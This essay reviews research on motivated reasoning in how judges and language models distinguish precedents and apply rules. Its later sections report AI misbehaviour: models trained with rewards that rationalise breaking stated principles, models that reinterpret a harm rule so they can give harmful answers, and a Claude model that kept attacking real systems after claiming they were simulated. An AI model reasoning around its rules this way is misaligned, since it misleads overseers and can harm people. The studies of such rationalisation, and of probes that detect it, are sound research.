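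If the results hold for real case files, a model that omits a factor from its description may still have registered it. The study did not test whether the features the researchers found affect what a model writes. A model that favours the plaintiff might register that she took no precautions but leave this out of its summary, much as some trained models rationalise what they have done.

An auditor could look for such omissions by running the classifier on the model's activations while the model reads a file, then comparing the results with its written description. For passages as clear as those in the study, a keyword search would probably find most of the same omissions. The classifier would be more useful when a file describes a factor in unfamiliar words, or uses the familiar words for something else. If the facts are disputed, the auditor also has to judge which description is right,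 and may have a preferred outcome too.

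## How people with a preferred outcome treat precedents

Few researchers have tested for biased distinguishing directly, by holding two cases fixed and changing which outcome people prefer. Most experiments on bias in legal reasoning leave out precedent, and those that include it mostly record who won, so they provide only indirect evidence about distinguishing.

Some judges say openly that they start from the outcome. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* (Lu and Chen, 2024) quotes a 2017 interview with Richard Posner, who had just left a federal appeals court. Posner said that he first asked what a sensible resolution would be, and only then checked whether a Supreme Court precedent or some other legal obstacle stood in the way. He said such precedents are "often extremely easy to get around". Other judges may not work like this, or may do so without knowing it.

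### Judging how similar a precedent is

The experiments that most closely resemble distinguishing a precedent are in Braman and Nelson's *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (2007). Participants read a mock newspaper article that described a dispute over unlawful discrimination and an earlier case that served as a precedent, and they judged how analogous the two cases were. The participants were undergraduates in the first experiment and both undergraduates and law students in the second.

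In both experiments, participants were more likely to see the earlier case as analogous when its outcome supported their policy views in the new dispute. Someone who thinks a precedent is unlike the new case has a reason to set it aside, so this tendency is a plausible first step in biased distinguishing.

Braman and Nelson expected the bias to be strongest when the two cases were moderately similar. A reader will find it hard to convince herself that two cases differ if they match on almost every point, or that they are alike if they share almost nothing. When they are moderately similar, she can find honest support for either view. The evidence in both experiments fits this prediction, as well as Kunda's claim that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can build a respectable case for it.

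If this is right, formal limits on distinguishing probably help most when they make it clearer whether two cases are alike. If Jack is unsure how alike Emma's and Max's evenings were, his wish for quiet can affect his impression. A list of factors reduces the comparison to a few specific questions, some of which have obvious answers.

Legal training did not appear to weaken the bias, although law students and the other participants viewed the cases differently in some respects. However, a participant who thought the precedent only loosely analogous might still have followed it if she had been a judge ruling on the case and had to give reasons.

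Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) raise two further objections in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*. Neither experiment included judges, whose training and experience may protect them from bias in ways that a few years of law school do not. The dispute also involved a conflict between free speech and the principle against discrimination, and lawyers may legitimately draw on their values when they reconcile the two. A participant who cares strongly about free speech might sincerely and properly find a free-speech precedent more relevant. This is a fair point about which precedent participants choose, but it is a weaker defense of judgments that change with the precedent's outcome, since how similar two disputes are shouldn't depend on who won the first.

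### Changing which reasons count most

A biased reasoner can also accept every listed similarity and difference but change how much weight each one gets. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of this in hiring and college admissions. The candidates differed in gender or race, and participants who preferred one candidate inflated the value of whichever qualifications that candidate had. This let them choose by gender or race while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves.

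The studies concerned candidates rather than precedents, but in the reason model's terms, the participants adjusted their ranking of reasons to fit their preferred outcome. A binding record of past decisions would have made it harder for them to reverse that ranking later, but would not have restrained their first choice.

People's respect for precedent may also depend on what they think of the particular precedent. Saks and Borgida (2026), in *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, studied Americans' reactions to two Supreme Court decisions that broke with precedent. *Dobbs* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion, and *Loper Bright* (2024) ended a doctrine under which courts deferred to government agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Ideology and attitudes towards precedent both influenced whether people thought the Court should have upheld the earlier law, to degrees that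 varied by case. The study does not test how people distinguish precedents, because both decisions were overrulings, but it suggests that the public would be unreliable critics of a biased distinction, since some of them would share the bias.

### Judges and political disputes

Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment with 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each participant decided two problems about the meaning of a statute, which Kahan describes in a Cultural Cognition Project post, *They saw a statutory ambiguity*.

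In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water bottles in a desert wildlife preserve had deposited "debris" there. In one version an immigrant-aid group left the bottles for people crossing the border illegally, and in the other they belonged to workers building a border fence. In the second problem, participants had to decide whether a police officer had "knowingly" broken the law when he released information he knew was confidential but didn't realise that this was illegal. The information went either to a centre that told people where they could get abortions or to a religious centre that counselled them on alternatives.

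Members of the public tended to find a violation when that suited their cultural values. The judges mostly found no violation in the first problem and a violation in the second, whatever their values and whichever version they read. Lawyers answered much as the judges did, while law students were only modestly less biased than the public.

The judges split along the same cultural lines as everyone else on the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect judges from political bias, but only while they are reasoning about law. The researchers borrow Karl Llewellyn's term "situation sense" for a trained habit of noticing the features of a case that matter. A judge with this habit might ignore an irrelevant difference between two cases even if relying on it would help the side she likes.

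The experiment did not test how judges treat precedents, because both problems were about statutes and gave the judges no precedent to follow or distinguish. The judges' agreement also suggests that trained lawyers found the answers fairly clear, and on Braman and Nelson's theory, bias has little effect when a question is clear. The results are good evidence that judges' politics do not affect every legal question they decide, but weaker evidence about whether politics affects how they treat a debatable difference between two cases.

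Political values may also affect how people see the facts, much as the airline adjudicator's sympathies might affect how severe an allergy seems to her. In an earlier experiment that Kahan describes in the same post, 200 members of the public watched a video of a protest. He and his colleagues told half that the protesters were outside an abortion clinic, and the other half that they were opposing the military's exclusion of openly gay people. People with the same values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and threatened passers-by, depending on which protest they thought they were watching. The participants all acted as jurors, so the study does not show whether judges see facts the same way.

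### Judges and sympathetic parties

A judge may also want someone to win for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave judges legal problems in which one group read about a likeable party and another about an unpleasant one. One problem, which they describe in a summary on *Reason* magazine's website, was a challenge to a jail's policy of strip-searching all new inmates. Judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when the plaintiff was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would cover every inmate.

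Kahan and colleagues reply that in some of these experiments the sympathetic facts were legally relevant. In one problem, a statute allowed medical marijuana for serious or debilitating conditions. The sympathetic defendant had severe pain from bone cancer, while the unsympathetic one had occasional mild seizures, which his own document said were not debilitating. An impartial judge could easily have treated them differently. This objection seems weaker for the strip-search problem, because the judges were ruling on a policy for everyone.

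Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, added precedent to an experiment of this kind. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal before the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supplying a separate armed group that he knew was committing them. His help was not "specifically directed" at the crimes, and the only legal issue was whether it had to be.

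The researchers randomly assigned each judge one of two defendants, who differed in ways that had no bearing on guilt. Vuković was a Serbian nationalist who had told the court he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Horvat was a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation.

Each judge also received one of two precedents, and the briefs offered a way around either:

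- *Šainović* held that specific direction was not required, which counted against the defendant. The defence pointed out that the man in that case had served in the same army as those he helped and had been at the scene.
- *Vasiljević* described aiding and abetting as requiring specific direction, which counted in the defendant's favour. The prosecution replied that the court had mentioned this only in passing, while explaining a different basis for liability.

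Judges upheld the conviction of Vuković in 13 of 15 cases and of Horvat in 7 of 17, a gap of about 45 percentage points. The precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Three judges apparently entered the wrong decision, since their written reasons support the opposite one. Correcting those entries still leaves a gap of 40 points.

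Biased distinguishing would produce this pattern. If every judge followed a precedent that helped the side she preferred and distinguished one that did not, the outcome would depend on the defendant and not on which precedent she received. But judges who ignored precedent would produce the same pattern, so the outcomes alone cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart.

### What the judges wrote

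The judges' written reasons give some further evidence. The study's *Online Appendix* reprints them in full and records whether each judge mentioned the precedent in them and whether each judge followed it. The table counts only judges who mentioned the precedent.

| Defendant | Followed the precedent against him | Followed the precedent for him |
|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
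| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |

Both columns show the pattern expected from biased judges. Judges followed the precedent against the defendant more often when he was Vuković, and the precedent in his favour more often when he was Horvat. But the counts are very small. In the first column, only three judges declined to follow the precedent, all with Horvat as the defendant, and that would happen about 12 percent of the time even if the defendant made no difference.

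Only one of those three judges clearly distinguished *Šainović*, writing that the earlier defendant had commanded the criminal unit and been at the scene, while Horvat had done neither. Another judge, given the same defendant and precedent, also noticed the difference in distance but dismissed it, reasoning that modern communications let commanders control events far away. Both arguments are reasonable, so one cannot tell from them whether sympathy influenced either judge.

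The judges also differed in how they treated dicta, which are passing remarks in an opinion that do not bind later courts. One judge deciding Vuković's case rejected the statement in *Vasiljević* as dicta. Another judge deciding the same case acknowledged that the statement in *Šainović* was dicta but thought it should become law. Both ruled against Vuković. This may not be a double standard, because two different people wrote the opinions, and *Šainović* contains a long analysis of the issue while *Vasiljević* contains very little.

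Although the defendant's character best predicted the result, none of the judges' written reasons relied on it, according to Spamann and Klöhn. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to say that it came too late.

### The same case in seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?*, extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Outside the United States, they added a third precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision in the case they had used as the basis for the appeal. This precedent required specific direction, and its facts were the same as those in the appeal, so the judges had no factual grounds for distinguishing it.

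Even this precedent had little visible effect. Judges who received it upheld the conviction six percentage points less often than those who received the precedent against the defendant. If precedent had no influence, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16 percent of the time. The gap between the two defendants was nine points, which chance would produce about 6 percent of the time. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, its effect was eleven points, but still uncertain.

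A loophole in distinguishing cannot explain why judges disregarded a precedent with identical facts. All the Indian judges who received such a precedent upheld the conviction despite it. They may have thought the precedent wrong, or not felt bound by it. Most of the countries in the study have no formal rule of binding precedent, and the earlier decisions came from the tribunal the judges imagined sitting on, not from a higher court. No one could reverse the judges' own decisions either. Spamann and colleagues accept that courts follow clear rulings from higher courts, and cite the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, which every US court has since respected.

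The published version, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), has "No Precedent Effects" in its title, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The researchers estimate that the precedent against the defendant multiplied the odds of upholding the conviction by between 0.7 and 4, compared with the precedent on identical facts. A factor of 4 would raise the rate of upheld convictions from 75 to about 92 percent, so the data are consistent with a substantial effect as well as with none.

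*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) analysed the Chinese judges separately and found that they did respond to precedent. Of those given the precedent with identical facts, 60 percent overturned the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 percent of those given the other two precedents. Yet only 29 percent of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite ordinary past cases as the basis for a judgment, so they may be used to relying on precedents without citing them. The American judges, by contrast, discussed precedents that had no detectable effect on their decisions. A study of written opinions alone could therefore overestimate the influence of precedent in the United States and miss it in China.

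### Why the studies of judges disagree

Kahan's judges resisted bias while Spamann's apparently did not, perhaps partly because the two teams studied different preferences. Kahan and colleagues looked for disagreement between judges with opposing values, whereas Spamann's team used Vuković, whom almost any judge would dislike. Both results fit the finding by Wistrich and colleagues that sympathy affected judges but the judges' political ideology made no difference.

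The legal questions also differed. Kahan's judges largely agreed on the answers, while the tribunal's own appeal judges had disagreed about specific direction. An older study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues review, found a similar contrast within one group of judges. Their opinions on the death penalty were related to whether they treated deterrence research as decisive for the penalty's constitutionality, but not to whether they would admit that research as evidence. Admissibility is probably the more settled question, though judges may also legitimately bring moral views to a constitutional question.

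The 45-point gap came from only 32 judges and shrank to nine points in the larger study. American judges made up about a tenth of that larger sample, so a 45-point gap among them would by itself account for roughly half of the nine points. In a later preregistered experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy.

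They also found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that a precise rule constrained judges more than a vague standard. This fits poorly with the strict rule view, according to which clear rules should restrain a biased judge. But the experiment had so few judges that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Kahan's result seems more secure than Spamann's, but it supports a narrower claim, that judges can keep their politics out of questions on which lawyers broadly agree. Spamann's experiments give reason to doubt that a precedent will settle an open question, but the size of the effect of sympathy for a party is very uncertain and may depend on how repellent the party is.

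Studies of students do not resolve the disagreement. In Kahan's experiment, law students were more biased than judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and found the opposite. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy and not with the law, while the students' decisions showed the reverse pattern. Braman and Nelson's results may therefore overstate or understate how judges would compare two cases.

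### Partisan patterns in published opinions

Lu and Chen looked for motivated reasoning in 318,474 opinions that US federal appeals courts published between 1891 and 2013. They trained computer models to guess a judge's political party, either from the opening of an opinion or from the earlier appeals cases it cites. The average score for models using the opening text rose towards 0.8 after 1950, while the score for those using citations stayed lower throughout but consistently above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

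This suggests that precedent limits judges more than language does, or at least that partisanship is harder to detect in citations. But judges cite cases they distinguish as well as cases they follow, and the model does not separate the two. Two judges could cite the same precedents and treat them in opposite ways. Party differences may also reflect honest disagreements about how to read the law, an objection Kahan and colleagues make to observational studies in general.

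In the same study, the score fell by about 0.03 for wording and 0.04 for citations when a panel of three judges included members of both parties, and dissents became slightly more common. Having a colleague with different leanings may make judges more careful about their arguments. Their decisions may have been just as partisan, though, because a judge who expects criticism could write a more neutral opinion for the same result. Judges in contention for a Supreme Court seat cited precedents in a somewhat more partisan way during a vacancy, which looks more like strategy than unconscious bias.

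### Measuring biased distinguishing directly

An experiment that tested distinguishing directly would need to vary both which party the judge prefers and how the new case differs from the precedent. Researchers could write one precedent and three versions of a new case. The first version would differ from the precedent only in irrelevant details, the second in a way that lawyers find debatable, and the third in a way that nearly all lawyers accept as important. Independent lawyers who knew nothing about the parties' characters would sort the differences into these categories beforehand.

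In each version, half the judges would sympathise with the party who wants to escape the precedent and half with the party who relies on it. The researchers would fix the facts and tell the judges that the precedent came from a higher court, which they could not overrule. Each judge would then say whether she was following the precedent, distinguishing it or rereading its ratio, and why. For a given difference *d*, the bias is

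B(*d*) = share who distinguish when the precedent blocks the outcome they prefer − share who distinguish when it supports that outcome

Because the two cases stay the same, impartial judges would have a B of about zero, however often they distinguished. Braman and Nelson's theory predicts a high B for the debatable difference and a low B for the other two. A high B for the irrelevant difference would mean that judges were evading even the most basic limit on distinguishing. Adding a group of judges who received no precedent would show whether the precedent restrained anyone. Repeating the experiment with a precedent for the other side would test whether the result depended on one unusual case.

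The main obstacle is finding enough judges. If 60 percent of judges distinguished an unwelcome precedent and 40 percent distinguished a welcome one, the researchers would need about 95 judges in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The three versions together would need about 570, nearly twice as many as in the seven-country study. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 390 in each group. Giving each judge several shorter cases would reduce the number needed but lose the full briefs and long deliberation that made Spamann's experiments realistic.

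The same design could test a remedy. Some judges would compare the cases and record which differences they thought mattered before learning anything about the parties. They would then read about the parties and decide. If B fell among these judges, courts could try something similar, such as having one judge who has not seen the parties identify the relevant differences for another who has.

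## How language models handle distinctions and preferred outcomes

Researchers can run experiments on language models that would be difficult or impossible with judges, such as giving a model the same dispute a thousand times or training it to favour one kind of outcome. They can therefore study separately whether a model can tell relevant differences between cases from irrelevant ones, and whether a model trained to favour an outcome distorts its reasoning to reach it. A model could be bad at identifying relevant differences without being biased, and one that was very good at it could still use the skill to get around precedents.

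### Finding the differences that matter

Zhang and colleagues define a significant distinction as a difference that leaves a gap in the argument from the precedent which no other fact fills. They tested six models from mid-2025 on this definition. For each of three tasks, they generated 253 pairs of artificial trade-secrets cases, with four of CATO's factors in each case. They gave the models the definitions and, for the two harder tasks, a diagram of CATO's hierarchy. A program that applies the definitions mechanically supplied the correct answers.

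All six models listed every possible distinction in every pair, but they often couldn't work out whether a distinction was significant. The five models that write out their reasoning before answering scored 65 to 92 percent when analysing one given distinction, and 11 to 34 percent when finding all the significant ones. The sixth, a version of Qwen3 that answers directly, scored 30 percent and zero on these tasks.

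The scores on the full set make the models look worse than they were, because Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the program's list exactly. A model that found three of four significant distinctions scored the same as one that found none. Suppose a pair contains four distinctions, as in one of their worked examples, and a model judges each correctly 79 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all four right only 38 percent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for each of the five reasoning models.

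| Model | Correct on one distinction | Expected on four | Correct on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 18% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 35% | 23% |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 79% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 72% | 23% |

Exact matching could account for nearly all of Qwen3's drop, but not for GPT-5's. Two cases with four factors each can differ in at most eight factors, and even with eight differences, GPT-5 should have got about 52 percent of the pairs right if exact matching alone caused the drop. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues generated different pairs for each task, but GPT-5 seems to have had trouble keeping track of several distinctions at once.

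The published exact-match scores also don't separate missed distinctions from false ones. A model that misses a significant distinction will follow a precedent too readily. Only false distinctions widen the loophole, because they let a model escape a precedent that should have held. In one example, the defendant had won the precedent, and gpt-oss-120b reported that the new plaintiff could distinguish it because the new defendant's product was identical to hers. Its analysis left out that the earlier plaintiff could show invasive techniques, which supported the same legal issue.

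Most of the models wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones. GPT-5 used 45 percent more reasoning when it got a single distinction wrong. This is weak evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because hard pairs probably require more reasoning and also cause more errors.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on 2026 models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The task is also mechanical enough that an AI agent able to write and run code might rebuild the program that supplied the answers. A high score would not show whether the agent could find the factors in an ordinary case file.

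Getting outcomes right would not show that a model reasons well either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people and language models rated a model's reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights in three settings. In two of them, the model agreed with the court 77 percent of the time, the same rate it would have achieved by always answering "violation". In the third, it got one more case right. Yet the ratings of its reasoning differed markedly between the settings.

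### A model in place of the judge

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. As in the earlier study, they varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which way the precedent pointed. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and the defendant's character did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, while judges had shown the opposite one.

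*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had the model Claude write and then lightly edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version told it to consider sympathy. Even when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

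The experiment shows that a precedent can determine how a language model decides an open question, even when the briefs give reasons not to follow it. The defence had tried to distinguish one precedent, and the prosecution had dismissed the other as a passing remark. To the extent that GPT-4o followed whichever precedent it received, it rejected both arguments. But a model that never distinguished precedents would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o can tell a good distinction from a bad one.

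The GPT-4o study is also weak evidence about motivated reasoning, because the model may have had no preference to resist. People tend to sympathize with a remorseful defendant, but nothing suggests that GPT-4o's training had inclined it towards either man. A test of the loophole needs a preference that influences the model. The study's many answers also came from one model responding to one appeal, so they describe a single decision-maker, while the original study had about thirty.

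Posner and Saran treat the model's formalism as a limitation because they assume that experienced judges decide better than students. Judges may well know when a precedent would lead to an unjust result, but the defendants' characters had no bearing on their guilt, so ignoring character seems a poor example of lacking judgment.

Katz and Zamir (2026) ran a larger follow-up, reported in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The disputes set a legal rule against justice in the particular case. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Neither precedents nor a requirement to give reasons had much effect on the models,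 though both affected people. The result for precedents differs from the earlier finding. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, whereas similar prompts had not worked for Posner and Saran.

These results may be compatible. In the war-crimes appeal the law was unclear, and the precedent helped clarify it. If the model already treats a written rule as settling a dispute, a precedent adds little.

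### Following the outcome and comparing the facts

An experiment with newer models supports this explanation. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 decide refund requests and insurance claims under written policies. Each request came with three past cases. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

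In one of them, a customer wants the games shop Steam to refund a game he bought nine days ago and has played for three hours, because an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to the shop's discretion. The past cases are near-copies of the request. Some are stronger, with less playing time, and others are weaker, such as one in which the player had been banned from the game.

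Yao and colleagues changed only the recorded decisions in these past cases. The table gives the share of 65 such requests that DeepSeek approved, averaged over six attempts at each. With no past cases, it approved 55 percent.

| Recorded decision in the past cases | Past cases stronger than the request | Past cases weaker than the request |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
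| Denied | 6% | 29% |

The top and bottom rows roughly fit the result model. Under that model, a request should succeed if weaker requests succeeded and fail if stronger ones failed. DeepSeek approved 74 percent of requests of the first kind and 6 percent of the second. In the other two combinations, a court could distinguish the past cases, and the approval rates fall in between. The other two language models also moved towards the recorded decisions, by about 31 points on a set of invented policies. When Yao and colleagues used requests that were mostly clear to DeepSeek, with past cases adapted from other requests, the recorded decisions moved approval by only 4 points.

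The result in the middle row is harder to justify. With no past decisions to follow, DeepSeek still approved requests 26 points less often when it saw stronger cases than when it saw weaker ones. The stronger cases may have made it notice what the request lacked. Rejecting a request for that reason would be sensible if the missing feature were decisive under the policy, but the gap was about as large for requests that human annotators thought should succeed (25 points) as for those they thought should fail (23 points).

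DeepSeek may therefore have been treating insignificant differences as significant. Another possibility is a contrast effect, in which any strong example makes the next request look worse. Yao and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, a favourable precedent can hurt the person who relies on it, because it draws attention to what her case lacks.

The outcomes of past cases had much less influence, 9 points instead of 43, when the cases were adapted from a different request under the same policy. This is reasonable, since these cases differ in more ways from the request being decided. But their facts still shifted approval by 22 points. The models were told to apply the written policy and given no reason to favour approval or denial, so the experiment does not show what they would do with binding precedents and a preferred outcome.

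### Reasoning around written rules

A prompt can give a model something like a preference. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) assigned political and social identities to eight models. Models given a political identity were up to 90 percent more likely to evaluate evidence about gun control correctly when the right answer suited that identity. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed. But a model with an assigned identity may only be role-playing, so preferences that come from training are a better test.

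In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) created such preferences with reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's answers to make similar ones more likely. They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They rewarded one for complying with harmful requests and the other four for choosing safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs, respectively. They then prompted the models with principles that called for the opposite behavior.

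One question offered a choice between a garden that might contain hidden treasures or nothing at all, and a bamboo grove where the visitor was certain to find something useful. A model trained to choose safe options, but told to seek the highest potential payoff, picked the grove and wrote that the certainty of finding something was the highest potential reward. A model trained to take risks, but told to minimise them, picked the garden and described the risk as manageable. Each model mentioned the principle it was violating, and the first claimed to be following its principle.

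As training went on, all the models departed from the principles more often, and a second model rated their reasoning as less and less genuine. These ratings probably made the problem look worse than it was early in training, since the second model also seems to have flagged answers that followed the principles. But the untrained model was given the same principles, so the change from its behavior is good evidence that the rewards caused the problem.

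For the four choices about risk and delay, the model had to pick the answer it considered correct before going through the principles. This order produced more motivated reasoning than starting with the principles, but training still increased motivated reasoning substantially when the first question was left out. Richard Posner, a former appeals judge, described deciding cases in the same way, starting with the answer.

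In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the principles appeared only in the prompt. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained both the rules and the opposing preference into a model. They taught a constitution of five rules to gpt-oss-20b, a somewhat larger open model. One rule forbade helping anyone to cause serious harm. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. For comparison, they gave the same rewards to the original model, which had not learned the constitution.

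By the end of training, the models that knew the rules gave harmful answers about as often as the original model did. But 92 percent of their harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34 percent of the original model's. In one case, the reasoning was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". In another, about using stolen credit cards, it was that the crime put nobody's life at risk.

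These models had no precedents to distinguish, but they narrowed a rule instead of rejecting it, much as a court does in restrictive reinterpretation. The rule prohibited serious harm, which was interpreted as physical harm in the reasoning about credit cards. This fits Rigoni's point that a preferred outcome can affect how someone reads a rule, and suggests that banning new exceptions would do little to restrain such a model.

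Learning the rules seems to have changed what the models wrote more than what they did. At first, it slowed their shift toward harmful answers. Halfway through training, the models that knew the constitution gave harmful answers to 60 percent of the rewritten requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model. The rule against harm probably did not cause this delay, because a model that had learned the constitution without that rule shifted about as slowly. Kunda thought that the need for a justification limits motivated reasoning, but these models could nearly always produce one, and nothing shows that needing one held them back.

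Explaining the rules did not reduce motivated reasoning either. One version of the constitution gave no reasons for its rules, another told the model to follow them because the constitution said so, and the last derived most of them from loyalty to American interests. All three led to about the same amount of motivated reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Li and colleagues that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret them. Both findings could be right if explanations help until training rewards the opposite behavior. The comparison between versions is not very precise, because Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each.

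They also rewarded the conduct they wanted to study, and half the training prompts were maths problems. Ordinary training seldom rewards such conduct deliberately. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that accidental rewards for breaking rules may have contributed to recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated. The incident alone does not show what caused it. The model's argument misdescribed the facts, as did the airline adjudicator's finding about the allergy.

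### Rationalisation inside the model

The written reasoning in these experiments often revealed the bias, but a more careful rationalisation might look like an honest argument. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of rationalisation in the activations of three open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer B. If the model chose B only with the hint, they counted its reasoning as motivated. If it chose B both times, the hint had made no difference.

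This comparison changes only the pull towards an answer, and a direct test of judges would have to do the same. The hints changed answers most often on common-sense questions and least often on algebra problems, which fits Braman and Nelson's theory.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was motivated. They used only responses that did not mention the hint. A probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, did after reading all the reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

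In a harder test, the early probes had to distinguish motivated answers from all others, including those where the model later resisted the hint. They ranked a motivated case above a non-motivated one 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. So before the model begins to argue, its activations contain some information about whether it will give in to the hint, but the prediction is far from certain.

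Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to read the hinted answer from the model's activations at different points in the reasoning. For one model and one kind of hint, a probe identified it 99 percent of the time at the start and 95 percent at the end, but did little better than chance in the middle. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. This interpretation is reasonable, but they have not shown that the features their probes use cause the change of answer.

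Their method could help with a biased distinction that looks sound. However, in their tests the bias came from a hint in the prompt, and the questions were multiple-choice. A preference acquired in training may leave different traces, and researchers can't remove it by editing the prompt. To see what the model would have answered without the preference, they would need a second copy of the model that lacks it.

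### A preference and a precedent together

No published study appears to have taken a model trained to prefer one outcome and given it precedents that it could distinguish. Khursheed and colleagues' models had such a preference but had only written rules to apply. GPT-4o and the models that Yao and colleagues tested had past decisions to consider, but no known preference between the outcomes.

Results about rules may not carry over to precedents. To help with the stolen credit cards, the model had to claim that the crime was not serious harm, which most readers would reject. But a model can avoid following a precedent by pointing to a real difference between the cases, while accepting everything the earlier court decided. That might make biased reasoning easier to produce and harder to recognise. However, a fixed list of factors and a definition of significance would exclude many of the excuses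 that a vague phrase such as "serious harm" allows.

Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could train one copy of a model to favour plaintiffs and another to favour defendants, then give both the same pairs of cases, written as ordinary stories. Zhang and colleagues' program would identify the pairs with no significant distinction, where a model has no good reason to decline to follow the precedent. For these pairs, researchers could use the measure of bias proposed for judges to calculate how much more often a model declines to follow precedents that block the outcome it was trained to favour than precedents that support it.

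Comparing error rates for precedents that block a model's trained outcome with those for precedents that support it would separate bias from lack of skill. Suppose one model wrongly distinguishes 20 percent of precedents, whichever side they favour. Another wrongly distinguishes 35 percent of those that block its trained outcome and 5 percent of those that support it. If the two kinds of precedent are equally common, both models have the same overall accuracy, but only the second is biased, by 30 percentage points.

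The same experiment could test the remedy suggested for judges. Some copies would state which differences were significant before considering who should win, or would receive that analysis from an untrained copy. Other copies would name a winner first.
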